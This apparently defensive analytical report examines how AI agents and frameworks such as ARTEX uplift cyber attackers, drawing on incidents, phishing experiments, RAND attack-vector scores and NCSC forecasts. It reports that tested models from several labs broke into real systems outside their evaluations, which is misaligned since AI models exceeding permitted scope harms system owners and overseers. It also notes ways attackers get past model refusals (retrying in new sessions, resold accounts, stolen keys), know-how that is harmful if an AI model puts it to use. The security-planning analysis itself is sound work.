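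It is unlikely to explain everything, because others saw something similar. A CrowdStrike analyst told Johnson that the security company was following dozens of groups that increasingly let agents make decisions. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the American cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. These organisations may have been watching some of the same campaigns, so their observations are not entirely independent.

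The technology outages in the United States that autumn are poor evidence either way. Officials attributed most of them to technical problems, and Johnson reports that some appear to have been caused by the rush to install patches for flaws that AI had found.

#### The attack on the European Commission

The best-known victim was the European Commission, which detected an attack on 22 October and confirmed it on 19 November. Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026) describes it as the first attack using an AI tool that the EU had reported. The Commission did not name the tool, but Politico reported that the EU's cybersecurity service had identified it as ARTEX.

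*European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack disrupted personnel systems, including payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. Some of the disruption occurred because the Commission took several services offline to protect them. The Commission found no evidence of a data breach affecting its staff as a whole and knew of no ransom demand. The full extent of the damage was still unclear, according to *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

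Nobody has publicly identified the attackers or their motive. Both criminals and state-sponsored groups use ARTEX, so the choice of tool doesn't reveal the attackers' tier, and the choice of victim doesn't either. The Commission had already disclosed two breaches in 2026, in January and March, before ARTEX existed. Attackers could evidently get into some of its systems without it, and the October incident doesn't show how much easier AI made breaking in.

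#### The FBI's warnings

The FBI first warned about ARTEX in mid-November. It reported that some attackers had gone from choosing a target to holding privileged (administrator-level) access in less than three hours. Its second warning, on 5 December, covered attack frameworks in general. By then it had seen campaigns dating back to at least October against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement organisations.

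Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reports that the FBI published 102 internet addresses for defenders to watch for and recommended containing attacks automatically. According to ThreatRoundup, human attackers still chose the targets and supervised the frameworks. The FBI did not name any victims or attackers, or say how many incidents it knew about.

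ThreatRoundup also gives one of the few available numbers. A search of internet scanning data up to 24 November found 8,427 ARTEX control panels that their operators had left visible online. About 90 per cent of them first appeared after the code-sharing site GitHub stopped hosting ARTEX on 8 October.

The number of panels found differs from the number of attackers because some panels belonged to researchers and professional testers, one attacker could run several, and careful operators would have hidden theirs. The scans may also have found some panels long after their owners set them up. Still, judging by the figure, removing ARTEX from GitHub seems to have done little to stop it from spreading.

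### How the autumn reports change the picture

By late 2026, attackers were using agents in real operations across many sectors, which was the clearest gap in the forum data. Hughes and colleagues had reasoned that a really useful tool would lead to products and guides that criminals shared. ARTEX nearly meets that test, although it came from the security industry, not the forums. Its origin fits their broader view that cybercriminals rarely invent new technology and mostly adapt what others have built.

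Safeguards also seem to hinder attackers less than they hindered forum members in 2025. Those members found open models slow and weak, but the NCSC described the open models in use by autumn 2026 as cheap and capable. CrowdStrike's analyst said that attackers using older open models, such as DeepSeek's, could often get past a refusal by trying again in a new session.

The reports are much less useful for judging whether low-skilled people gained the most. The strongest example is an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, which the same analyst described to Johnson. The attacker named the target and asked the agent to find a way in, without suggesting how to search or what to attack. After 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it send commands to a database.

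The attack needed very little skill from the operator, but the operator may still have been highly skilled, since an expert who trusts the agent might give it equally brief instructions. A senior director at the security company SentinelOne, quoted in Martin's article on the Commission, believes that tools like ARTEX let people attack internet-facing devices with less skill than ever before. That fits the agent tests, but neither the NCSC nor the FBI has published a breakdown of attackers by skill. The conclusion that low-skilled users gain little from AI now looks out of date as a description of what the tools can do for them, but nobody has shown how many such users have taken advantage of this.

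It is also unclear which attribute improved most. Searching every exposed system for known weaknesses takes some skill and a lot of time, and the frameworks supply both. The NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but does not expect it to change their goals (annual review, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). In RAND's terms, this resembles adding people and working time to an OC1 or OC2 operation at least as much as adding the advanced expertise found at the top of the scale.

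A company that has patched its systems and exposes few of them to the internet should therefore be safer from these attacks than the organisations in the NCSC's reports. It would also have a good chance of noticing an attempt, because the frameworks try many things quickly and leave a lot of evidence in its logs. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden inside one company for months would have to work much more quietly, although the NCSC warns that future frameworks may be stealthier.

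## Expert estimates and risk models

Planners use expert judgement to estimate what they can't learn from tests and incident reports, such as how likely a crime syndicate is to bribe one of a company's engineers, or how much more damage ransomware will do next year because of AI. RAND's security levels depend on this judgement, because experts decided which tiers could use which attack vectors. Estimates of uplift across all attackers rely on it even more.

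### How RAND scored the attack vectors

RAND published feasibility scores, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), for each of its 38 attack vectors at each of the five attacker tiers. The vectors range from exploiting outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins. A score roughly represents the chance that a single operation can carry out the attack in the real world.

The imagined victim is an average technology company with only the common protections of SL1. For attacks that defeat a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts had to assume the company had that defence. An attack counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker reach the weights, even if the attacker needs other attacks to finish the theft. Taking over a random office device with no useful permissions doesn't count.

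RAND's definition combines three conditions. The weakness has to exist, the attacker has to be able to exploit it, and the attacker has to be willing to go ahead despite the cost and risk. If each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold, the chance of success is:

P(weakness exists) × P(attacker can exploit it) × P(attacker is willing)

Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a company has a weakness, a 20 per cent chance that an attacker can exploit it and a 50 per cent chance that the attacker is willing to try. The chance of all three is 8 per cent. If AI raises the chance that the attacker can exploit the weakness to 80 per cent, the combined chance rises to 32 per cent. Even perfect skill would raise it only to 40 per cent, because some companies don't have the weakness and some attackers won't take the risk. AI might also make attackers more willing by making an attempt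 cheaper. A planner who sees only a low combined chance can't tell which condition was responsible, and so can't tell how much a more skilled attacker would gain.

RAND collected initial estimates, showed experts the tentative results and then held workshops where they could debate them. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on the scores they thought were wrong. A score that nobody challenged may therefore have received little scrutiny. The published numbers are rough, rounded averages, and RAND disregarded opinions that contradicted known attacks.

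The experts agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, and more about digital attacks than about physical access, supply chains or human intelligence (recruiting, deceiving or pressuring people). They disagreed especially about attacks that read secrets from a device's physical emissions, and about who has a large supply of zero-days. The scores for weaker attackers using digital methods were therefore among the least disputed in 2024, but they are also the scores that AI agents are most likely to have made outdated.

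### How AI could change the risk without changing a score

The scores describe what was feasible at the time, and RAND warned that some could change substantially. RAND treated any score above 1 as feasible when it assigned defences to security levels, so a rise from 1 to 2 could mean that a defence is needed at a lower level. Eight vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5. If AI made one of these feasible for a crime syndicate (OC3), SL3 might lack a defence it needed.

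Each score covers one operation, so the scores don't reflect how many times attackers try. RAND noted that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If AI let attackers run 20 independent operations against a company instead of one, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, the company's risk would rise from 5 to about 64 per cent while every score stayed the same. The firewall campaign and the autumn's attack frameworks suggest that such an increase is realistic, at least for companies with weak protection.

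RAND scored OC3 by whichever member of the tier was best at each attack. An insider might set the score for an attack that needs access, while a syndicate sets the score for one that needs expertise. The OC3 scores can therefore combine strengths that no single attacker has. An insider who used AI to gain some of the syndicate's expertise would come closer to that combination and be more dangerous, but the scores might not change, because they already reflect the best attacker for each attack.

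### The 2026 scores for algorithmic insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeated the exercise for the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. They kept 38 attack vectors from the earlier framework and added six, including reading a researcher's screen over their shoulder and drawing out secrets in conversation. Twenty experts joined the main workshop in May 2025, half of them remotely.

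These experts gave yes-or-no ratings of whether an attack was feasible, which the researchers combined and converted to a five-point scale. The resulting score measures how much the experts agreed more than how likely the attack was to succeed. If all 20 experts thought an attack had a 30 per cent chance of success and considered that feasible, it would presumably get the top score. We therefore can't compare the 2024 and 2026 scores to see how much AI has helped attackers. The workshop took place more than a year before the report came out, so its ratings predate most of the agent tests.

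The experts judged several attacks feasible for every tier, including OC1. These included using exposed passwords or keys, exploiting badly configured systems, deceiving staff, obtaining secrets from former employees and compromising software the company depends on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that such attacks succeed mainly because defenders make mistakes. They cite an estimate that 5.5 of every 1,000 code updates on GitHub contain an unprotected password, key or similar secret.

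An amateur could already use an exposed password, so AI can't add much to that ability, but it can help the amateur find more exposed passwords. The firewall attacker got in through weak passwords and used AI to handle hundreds of victims. This is fairly good news for a company, because it can fix its own mistakes without having to predict how skilled attackers will become.

By contrast, the experts thought that tampering with hardware before it reached the company would be much harder for OC1 and OC2. It takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a long-term presence, which most amateurs lack.

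Some experts with a traditional cybersecurity background questioned whether advanced physical protections were worth the cost, while most from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. A different mix of experts might therefore have produced different security levels from the same facts.

### A risk model, step by step

The RAND scores don't estimate how many attacks will happen or how much damage they will do. Murray and colleagues attempted this in December 2025 with nine risk models, each for a different scenario. A scenario combines a tier with a type of attack, such as ransomware at OC3 or disruption of infrastructure at OC4. Each model estimates expected economic damage per year:

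Expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

For ransomware, the modeller first estimates how many OC3 groups carry out attacks and how often each one tries. The modeller then divides the attack into stages, using MITRE ATT&CK's categories, and estimates the probability of passing each stage. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds. Finally, the modeller estimates the average damage from a successful attack.

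The figures in this table are invented to show the calculation. The stage names in brackets are the MITRE categories.

| Factor | Little or no AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking groups | 50 | 60 | 1.20 |
| Attempts per group each year | 40 | 60 | 1.50 |
| Getting into the network (Initial Access) | 30% | 36% | 1.20 |
| Running malicious code (Execution) | 80% | 90% | 1.13 |
| All other stages combined | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
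| Encrypting the victim's files (Impact) | 75% | 90% | 1.20 |
| Harm per successful attack | $1 million | $1.1 million | 1.10 |

Without AI, the chance of success is 9 per cent and the expected harm is:

50 × 40 × 0.09 × $1 million = $180 million

With AI, the chance of success is about 14.6 per cent and the expected harm is:

60 × 60 × 0.1458 × $1.1 million ≈ $577 million

Expected harm more than triples, although no single factor rises by more than half. A study that measured only the chance of success would find an uplift ratio of 1.6 and miss about half of the increase in ratio terms.

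The factors also correspond loosely to attacker attributes. For example, when attacks require less skill, more groups may attempt them. The model can therefore represent AI improving some attributes more than others, if someone can estimate each factor separately.

#### Where the numbers came from

Murray and colleagues based the no-AI figures on threat intelligence and past cases, and one expert reviewed each model's figures. To estimate uplift, they asked how each factor would change if AI could solve increasingly difficult tasks from two benchmarks. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench uses flaws that companies had paid people for finding in real software.

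Both benchmarks test technical skill. They provide little evidence about how many more people will become attackers because a model can solve a hard challenge, or whether those people will choose bigger victims, so estimators still have to guess at both.

Nine human cybersecurity experts estimated the uplift for one of the nine risk models. They used a modified Delphi process, in which experts give estimates, discuss their disagreements and estimate again. AI models imitating experts with different backgrounds supplied estimates on a larger scale, and one human expert checked all the AI-generated uplift values for implausible answers.

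The researchers then combined the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each factor from the range an expert considers plausible, multiplies the values and records the product. Running the simulation separately for each expert preserves their disagreements. If half the experts expect $100 million of harm and half expect $1 billion, the result shows both estimates rather than an average that none of the experts expects.

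The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success, partly because a probability can't exceed 100 per cent. Their disagreement also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, so the estimates are least certain for the most capable AI, which matters most by late 2026.

The simulated experts gave probabilities similar to those of the human experts but often predicted much smaller increases in quantities. They also expressed less uncertainty, particularly about highly capable AI. A language model can give a narrow range without having better information, so this confidence is not evidence of accuracy.

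#### Uplift by tier

The models estimated that the best AI available at the time increased total risk in seven of the nine scenarios. Their risk estimates were significantly higher still for AI that could reliably solve every task in the benchmarks. All four factors contributed to the increases across the scenarios, and none dominated. Among MITRE's 14 categories, Initial Access, Execution and Impact gained the most, though the gains varied widely within each. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, because the method is new and the uncertainty is large.

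The risk models showed no clear pattern of AI helping low-level attackers more than high-level ones, or the reverse. This is compatible with the experiments in which novices gained most, because those measured skill, while the models estimate expected damage. A novice's skill could improve more than an expert's while the expected damage from experts rises by a larger factor, for example because experts can now attack more valuable targets.

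The result is also weak evidence that tier doesn't matter, because the scenarios differ in attack type as well as tier. A gap between OC3 ransomware and OC4 disruption could come from either, and nine scenarios are too few to separate the two effects.

Simulated experts add a further problem, because the human panel covered only one scenario and so could not compare tiers. If AI mainly helps low-tier attackers by increasing their numbers, simulated experts who underestimate quantities would hide some of that uplift. For example, if the number of amateur attackers triples but a simulated expert predicts a 50% increase, the estimated harm would be half what it should be, even if every other figure were correct. Nobody knows whether the human experts' higher estimates are closer to the truth.

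This work is also not fully independent of the other evidence. It uses RAND's tiers, and its co-authors include Jair Aguirre, who led the RAND trial with human participants, and Asher Brass Gershovich, who led the study of algorithmic insights. Agreement among these sources would be weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups.

### The British assessment to 2028

NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), which looks ahead to 2028, draws on industry knowledge, academic research, public sources and classified intelligence. Academic panels lack that intelligence, and outsiders can't check it. The agency's annual review gives judgements for the same period.

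NCSC assessments use a fixed government probability scale, in which "likely" means 55 to 75 per cent, "highly likely" means 80 to 90 per cent, and "almost certain" means at least 95 per cent.

Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, gives the main judgements about states and ransomware. Telecompaper's *NCSC highlights growing threat of AI-enabled cyber attacks* lists the activities in which the NCSC expects attackers to gain. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports the agency's view on older technology.

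| Attackers | What the NCSC expects | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| China, Russia and other states | Routine use of AI in cyber operations for geopolitical goals by 2028 | Highly likely |
| Ransomware attackers | An attack on critical national infrastructure using AI-powered malware by 2028 | Highly likely |
| Hostile actors in general | Greater scale and efficiency, including in ransomware, exploiting flaws and deceiving people | Highly likely |
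| Attackers in general | Large-scale exploitation of known flaws in old technology by 2028 | Likely |

The agency also considers it almost certain that AI will act as a force multiplier, letting the same people achieve more. It names China as the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure. In a speech previewed in The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, attributed the expected rise in incidents to old weaknesses that attackers can now find and exploit on a much larger scale.

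The agency's incident data fits that explanation. Constantin reports that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: exploitation of flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or attacks on remote services. Some of these overlap with the attacks RAND's experts considered feasible even for amateurs. AI could therefore cause many more incidents without giving anyone the skills of an OC4 operation.

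The judgements in the table forecast who will use AI most effectively. They do not compare how much AI will improve the abilities of weak and strong attackers. China may be best placed to use AI because it already has the people, infrastructure and access to exploit what AI finds, and it could remain the most dangerous attacker even if amateurs' skills improved faster.

High confidence that something will happen also doesn't imply a large effect. Suppose criminals carry out 20 ransomware attacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of involving AI-powered malware. The chance of at least one such attack is:

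1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

That falls within the "highly likely" range even though AI-powered malware would feature in only about two of the 20 attacks.

The agency's earlier forecasts were similarly confident about direction. In January 2024, NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. Its 2025 assessment, which covered the period to 2027, said AI would almost certainly continue to make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient, leading to more frequent and intense attacks. A company can reasonably plan for more attacks based on these judgements, but they don't include a number it could use in a risk model.

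## Whether access, patience, money and legal reach stay fixed

An attacker who gains technical skill from AI may still have no way into the target, little money and no protection from the police. Planners can rely on these limits only if AI leaves them in place. AI leaves some in place, but it helps attackers get past others or makes them matter less.

### Getting access through a job

AI can help an attacker get hired. North Korea places IT workers with foreign companies under false identities and uses their pay to fund its weapons programmes. These schemes earned nearly $800 million in 2024, according to a US Treasury figure cited by the law firm Baker McKenzie.

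Anthropic's August 2025 report describes how some of these workers relied on Claude to invent careers, tailor job applications, practise for interviews and get answers during coding tests. But about 80 per cent of their use was consistent with already having a job. Building the visible parts of websites and apps made up 61 per cent of the activity, other programming 29 per cent and interview preparation 10 per cent.

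Anthropic believes these workers could not write basic code or communicate professionally without help. In one of the report's simulated examples, a worker asks what a smiley face means. North Korea used to train its IT workers for years at leading universities, which probably limited how many it could send into such jobs, and Anthropic argues that AI has removed this limit. If so, the added skill also gave the workers access, because anyone who passes the interview and keeps up with the work gets a login and the trust of colleagues.

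By contrast, IC3's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), a joint alert from several countries, says the workers often have high-level IT skills. Both this description and Anthropic's could be accurate, since Anthropic sees only the workers who use Claude, and the least skilled probably use it most.

How these groups divide their work may also explain some of the difference. *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) describes a group whose online workspaces the researcher joined under a pretext. One recruit had no technical skills and had never been to an interview. The group chose her for her spoken English and sent her to meet clients, while others did the technical work. Someone in her position would look helpless in an AI company's records even if her colleagues were good programmers.

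The workers also need help that AI doesn't provide. According to the IC3 alert, other people lend them identity documents and bank accounts, attend interviews for them and sometimes meet employers in person. Helpers in countries such as the United States run "laptop farms", where they receive company laptops and keep them connected so that the workers seem to be in the right country. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Nisos infiltrated one group that used AI in interviews but still depended on a laptop farm.

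A low-resource attacker would struggle to build such a network. But someone who already lives in the right country could apply under their own name without helpers, using AI to make up for weak skills. They would be easy to identify after a theft, though, and would probably get a fairly junior job, whereas RAND's example of an OC3 insider is a senior researcher. How much a junior developer could steal depends on how well the company separates its model weights from its ordinary systems.

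### Getting access through phishing

Phishing, which tricks people into opening a malicious link or giving away a password, is a quicker way to get a login. Spear phishing uses messages written for a particular person. The two main experiments that tested AI-written spear phishing on real people produced conflicting results about how it compares with the work of human experts.

*Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) found that fully automated emails did as well as emails by human experts. But in a much larger experiment at a German university, reported in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), a human expert did more than twice as well as the AI.

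| | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 101 volunteers | 7,741 university employees |
| What they expected | Targeted marketing emails | A phishing exercise at some point |
| Clicked on AI-written spear phishing | 54% | 10.0% |
| Clicked on human-written spear phishing | 54% | 24.2% |
| Clicked on ordinary phishing | 12% | About 4% |
| Cost per AI-written email | About 4 cents | About 3 cents |

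The equal result in the smaller experiment is weak evidence that AI matches experts. Each group had about 25 people, so the margin of error on the difference is about plus or minus 27 percentage points. The experts also had a harder task, because they sent one email to their whole group, while the AI researched each recipient and wrote to them individually, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024).

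In the German experiment, a senior security researcher spent five minutes reading about each of 100 people and two minutes writing to each one. That is a fairer comparison, although it depends on one person's talent. The AI was at a disadvantage because Czybik and colleagues used small models on their own hardware, as a secretive attacker might. In a small trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles of the recipients, so stronger models may have narrowed the gap by now.

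Whether the gap matters depends on whom the attacker needs to reach. Suppose only ten employees can reach the weights, and each clicks independently at the rate found in the German experiment. The chance that at least one clicks is:

AI-written emails: 1 − 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Expert-written emails: 1 − 0.758¹⁰ ≈ 0.94

If fooling any one of a company's 1,000 employees is enough, both chances are practically 100 per cent. AI-written phishing is therefore most useful for getting a first, ordinary login. The German researchers also found that people with the most public information about them were the least likely to click on the AI's emails. Well-known researchers at an AI company might likewise be harder to fool, although the study doesn't show whether such people are more careful or the AI wrote worse emails when it had more material.

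A click is also several steps away from access, and both experiments stopped at the click. A company that requires a second check at login could still keep out an attacker who has stolen a password. Filtering the emails is harder. The university's commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 messages, although defenders could have blocked the repeated sender names once they noticed the campaign.

Agents can also find logins without tricking anyone. During security evaluations in summer 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems outside the tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that they mostly used basic methods, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. An outsider with an agent still starts with no access, but they can get an ordinary login more easily than before if the company has left one exposed.

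Access that the attacker already has remains valuable, as the Akhter case showed.

### Machine persistence and human patience

An agent can try the same target hundreds of times without getting bored. In an argument summarised by Martin, Dave Chismon of Britain's NCSC says attacks suit this kind of automation because the software gets a clear signal when one works. A failed attack may do the attacker no harm, whereas a failed defensive action can shut down the defender's own systems.

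Part of what a patient attacker does is wait for a mistake, such as a server that someone forgot to update, and an agent can do the waiting. Suppose a company leaves a usable opening on 2 per cent of days, at random. Someone who tries for five days has about a 10 per cent chance of finding one. An agent that checks every day for 180 days has a chance of:

1 − 0.98¹⁸⁰ ≈ 0.97

The daily checks might be cheap. According to YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026), the Dutch national cybersecurity agency ran a laboratory test in which the attack framework ARTEX took over an outdated server running GitLab, a program for storing and managing code, in 35 minutes for €2. At €2 a day, 180 days would cost €360. The attacker would have to set up the checks, pay for them and act when one succeeded, which takes much less commitment than six months of personal effort.

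Detection changes the sum. Suppose that each failed check has a 5 per cent chance of alerting defenders who then shut the attacker out permanently. On any day the campaign ends in success with a probability of 0.02, ends in detection with a probability of 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049, or continues. Even with unlimited time, the chance of getting in is only:

0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.049) ≈ 0.29

These figures are invented. Detection probably matters less outside a network than inside it. Companies constantly receive automated probes from the internet and can rarely shut anyone out permanently, since the attacker can return from another address. Inside the network, an unusual login or a large file transfer is easier to connect to an intruder. A company that investigates such events forces the attacker to make fewer attempts and wait longer between them, which removes much of the advantage of easy retrying.

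Other parts of a long operation don't consist of repeated attempts. Recruiting an employee requires building a relationship, and each clumsy approach makes the next one harder. A spy already inside may need to do nothing for weeks. An AI agent could follow an instruction to wait, but the operator would have to judge when to end the wait and keep paying for the infrastructure.

Real cases provide little evidence that AI has made impatient people patient. The firewall attacker in the AWS report moved on from hardened targets, and the French speaker who attacked European institutions spread nine days of work over more than 50 of them. Using an agent still took a lot of the French speaker's attention. Faisal reports that the agent sent 5,779 requests to its model in that time, and the attacker's 1,801 orders come to about 200 a day. The models that AISI tested on Zero Energy, however, needed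 only an objective.

The longest campaign in Anthropic's report lasted nine months and targeted critical infrastructure in Vietnam. The attacker used Claude in 12 of the 14 categories of attack methods in MITRE's database and seems to have broken into major telecommunications providers and government databases. But Anthropic found signs of a Chinese state operation, and a state group would have had the patience for a long campaign without AI.

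Some amateurs are also patient, especially those with a grudge or an obsession. RAND's OC1 allows only several days for an operation, so an amateur who leaves an agent running for six months exceeds that limit without becoming more skilled.

### What $1,000 buys

RAND's OC1 attacker has up to $1,000 to spend on an operation. Sperisen and colleagues paid less than $20 for agents to solve all of the challenges in their retest. The same budget would therefore pay for at least this many repetitions of the whole set:

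$1,000 ÷ $20 = 50

RAND's figures for the tiers date from 2024, when an amateur would have had to do this work personally or pay someone else. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, an expert would use up the budget in ten hours. The agents took up to an hour per challenge, so running 50 repetitions one after another might take longer than OC1's several days, but an attacker can run several agents at once.

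For phishing, money almost stops being a limit. At 3 cents an email, $1,000 pays for about 33,000 personalised messages, far more than the number of employees at most companies. One person writing them by hand full-time would need about two years at the German expert's pace of seven minutes each, or more than nine years at the 34 minutes each that Heiding and colleagues needed to match their tool's research.

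AI can also make an unprofitable crime profitable. Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, played or showed scam calls to 4,100 American adults, and 16.5 per cent said they would or might comply. The researchers calculate that such calls lose money if the scammer pays people American wages to make them, but can make money with several of the AI voice models. The survey measured what people said they would do, so real compliance might be lower. Gangs that hire callers in poorer countries may already have been profitable, in which case they would gain less from AI.

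#### Comparing the labour of a criminal syndicate

A rough calculation suggests how far AI reduces the cost of a larger operation. Ten professionals working for three months, at 160 hours a month each, put in 4,800 hours, which is about the size of an OC3 operation. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost to break into Zero Energy was $168. AISI has estimated that an expert would need 20 hours for its easier range, The Last Ones. If each $168 run replaces 20 hours of expert work, the cost of replacing all the syndicate's labour is:

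(4,800 ÷ 20) × $168 ≈ $40,000

That is about 4 per cent of OC3's maximum budget, but four times OC2's and forty times OC1's. So even under these generous assumptions, $1,000 buys only about 120 hours of a syndicate's labour, or three working weeks for one professional.

The calculation also assumes that an agent can do everything the syndicate's people do. Agents can search for flaws and write emails, but they can't collect a laptop or meet an employee in a bar. Some of the 4,800 hours would also go into work where success is hard to recognize, and an agent might waste its operator's money on that work without the operator noticing.

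#### What the budget still can't buy

RAND gives the example of a $500,000 exploit for running code through the Chrome browser, which is 500 times the OC1 budget. An attacker whose AI agent found such a flaw by itself wouldn't need to buy one, but GPT-6 Astra solved none of the hardest challenges in Irregular's tests. A bribe within the OC1 budget would also be small compared with an AI researcher's salary.

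Attackers also have to pay for infrastructure. AI can write the software for their servers, but they still have to rent the servers, register internet domains and replace them when defenders block them. Czybik and colleagues assumed that their attacker would reuse domains to avoid registering too many, which would also make the campaign easier to recognise. An attacker who wants to hide their requests from AI companies also needs computing power to run a model themselves. The researchers assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for the single graphics chip they used, so $1,000 would pay for 500 hours. The strongest open-weight models need considerably more hardware.

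An attacker could get past these limits by using a ransom from an easier victim to pay for a harder attack, but none of the case reports describes an attacker doing this.

### Arrest, attribution and the power to compel

Besides Hayashi and the Akhter brothers, several other people have been arrested after attacks in which they used AI. Tokyo police arrested a 17-year-old from Osaka over an attack on an internet café chain at the end of January 2025. dev.ua's *ChatGPT helped a teenager from Osaka carry out a cyberattack* reports that he allegedly used ChatGPT to write the program that accessed nearly 7.25 million customer records. According to the New Jersey Institute of Technology's article *2026*, he was arrested about ten months after the attack, on 4 December, and said he had wanted to buy Pokémon cards.

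Japanese police also arrested a 15-year-old suspected of using ChatGPT in an attack that cancelled 46,812 subscriptions to an anime service. He had advanced computer skills, according to LevelUp's *15-Year-Old Student Arrested for Using ChatGPT to Hack Bandai Namco Anime Service*, but neither those skills nor AI kept the police from finding him.

The arrests show only that police catch some attackers who use AI. Nobody knows how many they miss. In late February, Tech Brew (2026) reported that nobody had attributed an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems to any person, group or country, although Anthropic had banned the accounts involved.

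AI may make it harder to work out who carried out an attack. Investigators sometimes recognise programmers by their coding habits, but Anthropic notes that AI-written code reflects the model's style. Agents can also build on a break-in that someone else began, and Sperisen and colleagues expect this to complicate attribution further.

But using AI also creates new evidence. A commercial AI company can record every request, including those that reveal the attacker's language, plans and mistakes. The French speaker's exposed server held all of the prompts and a token for the operator's Telegram account. An attacker can avoid the AI company's records by running an open model privately, but must then accept a weaker model and protect their own files.

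Hiding is different from having legal reach. An anonymous criminal is safe until someone identifies them, while a state can refuse to hand over its operators even after another country has named them. In the North Korean schemes, a worker inside North Korea has the state's protection, but an American who runs a laptop farm can go to prison.

The sources describe no case in which AI gave an attacker the legal power to compel others. A criminal can use AI to write threats, but the victim can go to the police. AI might help someone forge a convincing legal order, but this would be deception and would fail if the recipient checked the order.

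### Permission to use the strongest models

RAND's 2024 definitions don't specify which AI models an attacker can use. That was reasonable when the best public models could do little of an attacker's work, but some companies now restrict access to their most capable models. BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* points out that the beginner used a publicly available model much weaker than Claude Mythos, which only certain technology companies could use.

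The results of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy showed that the difference between two models can be very large. Two equally unskilled attackers with the same budget could therefore have very different chances of success if only one of them had the newer model without its safeguards.

AI companies try to deny attackers this resource by refusing requests and closing accounts. In October 2024, Anthropic's automated systems banned two of four accounts created by a North Korean group before the group sent any prompts, and the group abandoned the other two. But the safeguards didn't stop the beginner who breached 14 companies. BGR reports that they blocked this attacker only once, when Claude refused to help steal data from a particular person and their family.

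Some attackers can also get around the restrictions by using resold accounts, stolen keys or open-weight models. If open models keep trailing the leading models by several months, as AISI estimated in July, a restriction only delays low-resource attackers. The delay gives companies with early access time to find and fix their own flaws.

States depend less on permission to use AI models. A government with domestic AI companies may be able to order them to help, and one without them can pay for large amounts of computing power to run open models. Access to models could therefore widen the gap between weak and strong attackers, even as public models raise everyone's skill.

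### A verdict for each attribute

In the table, "raised" means AI gives a low-resource attacker more of the attribute. "Partly replaced" means the attacker needs less of it because AI does some of the same work. "Unchanged" means AI does neither to a significant extent.

| Attribute | Verdict | What the attacker still lacks | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Raised for ordinary logins and some remote jobs | A senior position, physical entry and trusted helpers | Moderate: large phishing experiment, but the job cases involve a state |
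| Patience | Partly replaced where repeated attempts are cheap and go unnoticed | The commitment to recruit people or stay hidden for months | Weak: mostly reasoning, with few long campaigns to study |
| People and working time | Partly replaced, to a large extent for technical work | People who can meet, persuade or impersonate others in person | Strong for technical work |
| Money | Partly replaced, because the same budget buys more | Enough for expensive exploits or large bribes | Strong for the falling cost of technical work; weak for reinvested profits |
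| Infrastructure | Partly replaced for software; unchanged for servers, domains and hardware | Replacements when defenders block it | Moderate |
| Legal reach | Unchanged | Protection after identification, and the power to compel | Fairly strong, though AI may make identification harder |
| Permission to use the strongest models | Unchanged | Early access without safeguards | Moderate: attackers often get around restrictions on weaker models |

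## What uneven uplift does to a single ranking of attackers

AI gives a low-resource attacker a lot of technical skill and working time, some access and no legal reach. A single ranking has to reduce these uneven gains to one position. One way to check whether it can is to compare two attackers attribute by attribute. One outranks the other if it is at least as strong on every attribute and stronger on at least one. If each is stronger on a different attribute, this comparison alone can't determine which ranks higher.

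How often that happens depends on how closely the attributes rise together. If they always rose together, any two attackers could be ranked. If seven attributes were completely unrelated, and no two attackers ever tied, the chance that one of a pair is ahead on all seven would be:

2 × (1/2)⁷ = 1/64

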